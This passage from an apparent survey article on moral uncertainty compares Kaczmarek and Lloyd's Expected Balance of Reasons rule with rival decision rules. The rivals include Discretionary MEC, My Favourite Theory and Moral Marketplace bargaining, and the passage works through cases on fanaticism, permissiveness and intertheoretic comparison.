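| A | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B and C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

Allowing both A and B scores best of these, so the person may do either. Like EBR, this approach gives people latitude because they have credence in theories that value it, but the two can disagree about particular cases. Barry and Tomlin think Sue must give away some of the $30,000, while EBR would let her keep it all unless the permissive theory only barely allowed this.

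Barry and Tomlin admit that their approach makes comparisons between theories even harder, since it requires comparing how bad a restricted choice is on one theory with how wrong an act is on another. MacAskill and colleagues also doubt that it makes sense to evaluate sets of acts morally, or to call a moral theory's demandingness morally bad. EBR needs neither kind of judgement, because it assesses acts one at a time.

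### Letting the agent decide

Sung's Discretionary MEC keeps the maximising framework but lets you decide whether to give your self-interested reasons their full weight, part of it or none. An act is permissible if it has the highest expected choiceworthiness at one or more of these weights.

Discretionary MEC gives people a range of choice but limits how far they can favour themselves. Suppose moral reasons favour a sacrifice by 2 units in expectation, and self-interest counts 5 units against it at full weight. The sacrifice is 2 units ahead if you ignore your own interests and 3 units behind if you count them fully, so you may either make it or refuse. If moral reasons favoured it by 6 units, you would have to make it, because self-interest could not outweigh them even at full weight.

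Sung defends this discretion by appealing to a common belief that self-interest can excuse people from acts but cannot oblige them to look after themselves. She also cites Jonathan Parry's argument that if a person repudiates the benefits an act would bring her, others cannot use those benefits to justify it. If you can exclude your interests from other people's justifications, perhaps you can exclude them from your own decisions too.

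Sung acknowledges a limit to the rule. Suppose firefighters will save a man from a burning building, but he will lose both legs before they arrive. You can prevent this only by suffering even worse injuries yourself. You are almost certain that the sacrifice is supererogatory, but you have a little credence in act utilitarianism, which forbids it because it increases the total harm. Ignoring your self-interested reasons doesn't help, because act utilitarianism treats your injuries as morally relevant. Discretionary MEC therefore forbids the sacrifice.

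Sung considers three responses. The first is to give your own interests negative weight, but she worries that this is ad hoc and may not work. The second is to have some credence in Selfless Utilitarianism, which counts only other people's welfare. If you give up 6 units of well-being to bring a stranger 5, the sacrifice scores −1 on act utilitarianism and +5 on Selfless Utilitarianism, so it is permissible if your credence in the selfless theory is at least a fifth of your credence in act utilitarianism. If the stranger gains only 1 unit, the scores are −5 and +1, and your credence in the selfless theory must be at least five times your credence in act utilitarianism. Sung finds a prohibition in that case acceptable. The third response is to accept the limit and point out that other versions of MEC forbid more.

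EBR can permit these sacrifices even when you have no credence in Selfless Utilitarianism, provided that the common-sense theory gives your own interests no requiring strength. Suppose you have 10% credence in act utilitarianism and the rest in common sense. Keeping your 6 units then has an expected requiring strength of 0.6, well below the justifying strength of 5 for helping the stranger. Even if the stranger gains only 1 unit, you may make the sacrifice if your credence in act utilitarianism is at most one in six.

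The two rules also differ in the source of a person's latitude. Sung's rule bases it on her authority over her own interests, whether or not she believes she has that authority, while EBR bases it on her credence in theories that give her options. If she has no such credence, EBR gives her no latitude. Sung's rule therefore offers more protection to someone with no credence in prerogatives, but it assumes an answer to a moral question about which she may be uncertain. It is also narrower, because discretion over your own interests doesn't obviously explain why you may save your child instead of ten strangers. EBR can represent that permission as another justifying reason.

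### Following one theory, or one's own desires

Under My Favourite Theory, an act is appropriate if and only if it is permissible according to the theory in which you have most credence. This rule requires no calculation or comparisons between theories, and it preserves options. If common sense is your favourite theory, you are free to choose in Self Sacrifice.

The drawback is that every other theory becomes irrelevant, however much is at stake. The rule also depends on how you divide up theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure exactly how much more, so she divides her credence among 98 versions at 1% each, and has 2% credence in utilitarianism. If each version counts as a separate theory, utilitarianism is her favourite, and she must follow it although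 she is 98% confident that it is wrong.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more elaborate version of the rule in 2014, but in 2022 Gustafsson published "Second thoughts about My Favourite Theory". Kaczmarek and Lloyd cite it as one source of the objections they consider decisive.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, keeps the averaging but replaces each theory's values with the agent's own desires. For each theory, you ask how much you would want each act if that theory were true, given both morality and whatever else you care about. You then choose the act with the highest average, weighted by your credence in each theory. Makins describes a lottery winner who has 40% credence in an impartial theory on which a donation to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and a gift to family 10, and 60% credence in a theory on which they are worth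 40 and 60. MEC favours the charity by 424 to 40. But if the winner would value the donation at only 30 supposing the impartial theory were true, and the other figures stayed the same, the gift to family would score higher, by 40 to 36.

Makins's rule prevents an improbable theory from dominating a decision merely because it assigns enormous values, and it replaces comparisons between theories with comparisons between one person's desires. But it doesn't restore moral options. Two people with the same moral beliefs may rationally act differently because they want different things, though each still has only one rational choice unless her desires produce a tie. Makins also accepts that a choice can be rational in this sense and still be open to moral criticism, so the rule doesn't settle whether someone in Self Sacrifice may keep her legs.

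## Cases that test the proposal, and its reception

EBR gives the verdict Kaczmarek and Lloyd want in Self Sacrifice, but they also construct several cases in which its verdicts are harder to accept.

### Acts that are certain to be wrong

Suppose you can do D, E or F, and you divide your credence equally between two theories, T1 and T2. T1 requires D and T2 requires F. Both theories hold that you have a moderate justification for doing E, but not enough to make it permissible.

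| Act | T1: requiring | T1: justifying | T2: requiring | T2: justifying | Expected requiring | Expected justifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

You are certain that E is wrong, because on each theory its justifying strength of 6 falls short of a requiring strength of 10. But the expected requiring strength it has to match is only 5, so E is appropriate under EBR, as are D and F. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find this surprising but not particularly implausible. You are sure that something of moderate strength justifies E, while you have only 50% credence that there is any reason at all for D, and the same goes for F. E also ranks below D and F under EBR, since they are both super-appropriate.

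This requires at least three options. If E and D were the only options and E were wrong on both theories, D's requiring strength would exceed E's justifying strength on each theory, and therefore on average. With a third option, F, D's requiring strength can exceed E's justifying strength on one theory and F's can exceed it on the other, while neither does so on average.

Ordinary moral hedging also needs a third option, but there the safe act is nearly the best on every theory. In Kaczmarek and Lloyd's hedging example, it scored 90 on both theories, against a best of 100. Neither theory recommends E or ranks it close to the best act. But E limits how badly you can go wrong, because it falls short of permissibility by 4 on both theories, while D and F are each permissible on one theory and fall short by 10 on the other. E therefore has the lowest expected wrongfulness, and a person who cared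 only about that would have to choose it.

Let D be a donation to a deworming charity, F a donation to a soup kitchen, and E keeping the money. You may keep the money because you are unsure who should receive it, even though you are certain that you must give it away. On these figures, each theory implies that the other's charity is worthless, so either donation has a 50% chance of achieving nothing that matters. It is reasonable for this to weaken the case for making a sacrifice, although the verdict sounds more like an excuse in a concrete case. If each theory gave the other's charity a strength of more than 2, either donation would have an expected requiring strength above 6, and you could no longer keep the money.

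### Tiny credences

A decision theory is fanatical if it prefers a tiny probability of an arbitrarily large payoff to a certain modest one. Suppose you have 99.9% credence in T1 and 0.1% in T2, and requiring and justifying strength are equal on both theories.

| Act | T1 (credence 0.999) | T2 (credence 0.001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| H | −100 | 1,000,000 | 900.1 |

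MEC and EBR both require H, even though you are almost certain that it is a bad choice. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define fanaticism formally and prove that MEC is fanatical to the maximum degree. Their result also covers EBR in cases like this, where the two rules agree. They also prove that ranking acts by their median score, weighted by credence, is not fanatical at all. But the median largely ignores how much is at stake, and with only two theories it follows whichever has more than half your credence.

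Kaczmarek and Lloyd suggest that fanaticism may be worth accepting, partly because the alternatives have strange implications too. They cite Hayden Wilkinson's argument that if you reject fanaticism, your decisions must sometimes depend on how unsure you are about how much moral value existed in Ancient Egypt. They also cite Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who argue that a non-fanatical theory must either let people pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Kaczmarek and Lloyd add that even the best rule may give strange results for someone with strange credences.

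Fanaticism is a problem for any rule that averages across theories without limiting the stakes. EBR also has a problem of its own, which Kaczmarek and Lloyd call excessive permissiveness. Suppose your credences are the same as before, but now T2 includes an enormous pure justifier for K:

| Act | T1: requiring | T1: justifying | T2: requiring | T2: justifying | Expected requiring | Expected justifying |
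|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| K | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100,000 | −100 | 100 |

Both theories give you strong requiring reasons against K, and you are 99.9% sure that nothing justifies it. K is still appropriate, because its expected justifying strength of 100 exceeds J's requiring strength of 10. Even a 0.01% credence in T2 would be enough, since K needs only to match J and 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10. The test does not use the figure of −100, so K would remain appropriate even if the reasons against it were a thousand times stronger, unless they also lowered its justifying strength or raised J's requiring strength.

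Kaczmarek and Lloyd take a more concrete example from Thomas's work on population ethics. On Thomas's view, we have a requiring reason to prevent the creation of utterly miserable lives, but only a purely justifying reason to create happy ones. K might then be an act that creates a great many happy people and one person whose life is not worth living. T1 denies that anything counts in favour of creating happy people. If each happy life added one unit of justification, a credence of 0.01% in T2 would make K appropriate once it created 100,000 happy people. A large enough population can make up for any lower credence, so at one in a million, K would have to create ten million happy people.

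One reply, which has some force, is that it is unclear how to avoid this result without accepting implausible ones elsewhere. The two alternative rules that Kaczmarek and Lloyd reject, Maximise Expected Requiring Strength and Minimise Expected Wrongfulness, both permit only J here, but they also require you to give up your legs in Self Sacrifice. Another way out would be to cap the amount by which justifying strength can exceed requiring strength, but EBR would then no longer guarantee that acts known to be permissible are appropriate. Suppose you are certain of a theory on which one act has a justifying strength of 1,000 and no requiring strength, and the only alternative has a requiring strength of 800. The first act is certainly permissible, yet a cap of 500 would make it inappropriate.

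The arguments for fanaticism give less support. They concern which gambles are better, and the reasons that bear on whether K is better than J count against K on both theories.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd also suggest, as they do for fanaticism, that the problem may be the unusual credences rather than EBR. Their own example makes this harder to believe, because Thomas's view is a serious position in population ethics and it would not be unusual to give it a 0.1% chance of being true.

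Their remaining reply is that K is *suber-appropriate* (modelled on "suberogatory"), meaning appropriate but much worse than another appropriate act. K's expected requiring strength is 110 units below J's, so EBR strongly favours J even though it permits both. This makes the verdict easier to accept. The verdict is also milder than fanaticism, because a tiny credence in T2 allows you to do K but never obliges you to. But the reply doesn't meet the objection that doing K at all would be reckless, because EBR still permits K.

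### A common scale

All these calculations assume that strengths on one theory can be compared with strengths on another. Kaczmarek and Lloyd call two theories unit-comparable if a difference in strength between two acts on one theory is some definite multiple of a difference between two acts on the other. Celsius and Fahrenheit are unit-comparable because a difference of 1°C is a difference of 1.8°F. If two moral theories are not unit-comparable, the averages in EBR are undefined, so the rule gives no guidance.

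Self Sacrifice avoids much of the difficulty by giving Muñoz's theory and Singer's the same value for each life saved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this method as the "common ground" approach, but many theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, have no obvious common ground. The choice of scale can also change the verdict. In the 50–50 case with five people at risk, refusing is appropriate by only 5.25 to 5. If all reasons were 20% stronger on Singer's theory, the figures would be 5.3 and 5.5, and you would have to rescue the five.

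Brian Hedden argues that some theories cannot be compared at all. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's happiness, and average utilitarianism values the average. Suppose we set the exchange rate at a population of eight billion, so that giving everyone one extra unit of happiness matters equally on both theories. In a population of 100, the same improvement would be worth 100 units on the total view and still eight billion on the average view, so the average view would dominate almost any decision. In a population of eight trillion, the improvement would matter a thousand times more on the total view. According to Hedden, any other exchange rate would only change the population size at which neither theory dominates.

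Kaczmarek and Lloyd attribute this to average utilitarianism. On that theory, giving one extra unit of happiness to the only being in existence matters exactly as much as giving one to each being in a population of a hundred billion. If a theory's own comparisons are absurd, correct comparisons between it and other theories may well look absurd too. This explains how an exchange rate could be correct and still have odd results, but it doesn't establish which rate is correct.

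They also borrow from MacAskill and his co-authors some examples of comparisons that people make easily. Killing animals is a much more serious wrong if they have rights as humans do than if they don't. Someone may once have considered stealing from big corporations mildly wrong and now consider it outrageous. These examples show that rough comparisons between moral views make sense. But EBR sometimes needs more precise comparisons, as the effect of a 20% change in Self Sacrifice shows.

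In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté (2023) argues that expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined, given only very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. EBR uses averages of the same kind, so it would be hard to exempt from this argument. Côté also argues that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty has pathological results, so switching to a rival would not solve every problem.

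EBR, unlike MEC, also needs a single conversion rate for requiring and justifying strength, because it compares the justifying strength of one act with the requiring strength of another. Kaczmarek and Lloyd define unit-comparability for requiring strength and then, in the same way, for justifying strength, which leaves open two different rates. Suppose we multiplied the justifying strengths in Singer's theory by 20 and left the requiring strengths unchanged. Refusing to save the five would then have a justifying strength of 10, against a requiring strength of 5 for rescuing them, and a theory that forbids refusal would appear to permit it.

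This complicates the repairs that Kaczmarek and Lloyd suggest for theories without a common scale. One uses Borda scores, which MacAskill has proposed for theories that only rank acts. An act's score depends on how many alternatives it beats. Tarsney (2019) objects that this implicitly turns rankings into quantities, and that the results depend on how one divides up the options. EBR faces a further difficulty, because separate rankings by requiring strength and by justifying strength would not show whether one act's justification is enough to match another's requirement. An adapted Borda method would have to rank both kinds of strength in a single list.

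The other repair is variance normalisation, which rescales theories so that their scores are equally spread out across all possible options. Here too, treating the two strengths separately can break Kaczmarek and Lloyd's principle that justifying strength is never lower than requiring strength. If we count only the two acts in Self Sacrifice, the requiring strengths on Muñoz's theory are 1/2 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2.25, and the justifying strengths are 10 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Dividing each set by its own standard deviation gives rescuing a requiring strength of about 2.2 but a justifying strength of only 2. Using a single divisor for both sets would avoid this, but someone would have to say how to choose it.

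Kaczmarek and Lloyd leave these adaptations to future work. They argue that a rule for comparable theories would be an achievement even if such theories turned out to be fairly rare.

### Bargaining between theories

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (*Ergo*, 2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop a rule that needs no common scale. They criticise the analogy with gambling that MEC's defenders rely on, because casino winnings all come in dollars, while it is controversial whether moral theories share any unit. They also think that a morally uncertain person should look for the best compromise between theories, not the best gamble. They don't claim that these objections refute MEC.

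Their main example is Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is sure that it would be wrong to give it to anything but the best cause. She has 60% credence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good, morally speaking, when spent on deworming pills as when spent on soup kitchens. She has 40% credence in a theory that reverses these values. If she gives d% of the money to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness of her donations is

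0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This is highest when d = 100, so under MEC she should give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide the money 60–40, in proportion to her credences.

Under their own rule, Moral Marketplace Theory, each theory has an imagined representative who owns a share of the money equal to Jane's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals. In Jane's case, neither has anything to gain from a deal, so the money is split 60–40. In another case, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which favours a contraception charity. Let f, c and m be the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that the result is worth 10f − 10c + 3m according to total utilitarianism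 and −10f + 10c + 3m according to anti-natalism. Without a deal, each representative funds its own favourite, the effects cancel out, and both values are 0. The rule picks the deal that maximises the product of the two gains (the Nash bargaining solution), which here is to spend everything on malaria nets, for a product of 3 × 3 = 9.

Multiplying either theory's values by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave the best deal unchanged. So a theory can't dominate the decision just because its values are enormous, and nobody has to compare the two theories' units.

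This approach is hard to reconcile with EBR. Both of Jane's theories require her to put her money to its best use, so requiring and justifying strength coincide, and EBR agrees with MEC that she should give everything to deworming. Under the bargaining rule, she should split the money. The two rules also differ in how they protect latitude. If someone has 80% credence that she may spend $500 on a television and 20% credence that she must donate the money, EBR allows her to buy the television, provided the permission is strong enough. Under the bargaining rule, she must donate at least $100, the share allotted to the theory that requires donation.

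Using EBR when theories share a scale and bargaining when they don't wouldn't reconcile the two approaches, because Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer to split Jane's money even on the assumption that her two theories are comparable. Kaczmarek and Lloyd also argue for EBR without relying on the analogy with factual uncertainty. They say that expected strengths should determine what is appropriate in the same way that actual strengths determine what is permissible. That argument still assumes that averaging is the right way to combine theories, which the bargaining paper disputes. Neither paper resolves the conflict. The EBR paper cites the bargaining paper for its criticism of the argument from analogy, and the bargaining paper cites the EBR paper only as an example of work on a restricted class of theories.

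The bargaining rule's verdicts can depend on whether choices are treated as one decision or several. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the choice about the money matters more, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters more. If she treats the two choices as one decision, the rule follows each theory on the choice it ranks as more important, so she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction. If she treats them as separate decisions, a concession on one can't be exchanged for a concession on the other, and any combination could be permissible. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide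 on now, so Jenny should consider both choices together. They also note that a normalised version of MEC faces the same problem, which suggests that EBR might too if it adopted variance normalisation.

### Reception

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a substantive reply to EBR. Lloyd published a separate article, *Moral Uncertainty and Expected Truthlikeness*, in *Synthese* in 2025. Jacob Ross's list of publications at USC Dornsife includes a 2026 handbook chapter on evaluative uncertainty.

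The closest rival is the view that Horton and Ross defended in the *Philosophical Review* in 2025. It answers the same complaints about MEC as EBR does, but it still relies on maximising. On their view, an option is morally permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some morally permissible preference. If morality allows you to care more about your legs or more about the five strangers, refusing and rescuing can each be best relative to a permissible preference. Latitude comes from the range of permissible preferences, much as it comes from the range of weights you may give your own interests in Sung's Discretionary MEC. The view therefore doesn't have to give any reason two strengths. Horton and Ross also designed it for people with credence in theories on which some evaluative questions have no determinate answer. EBR cannot yet handle such theories, because it requires a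 definite number for each strength.
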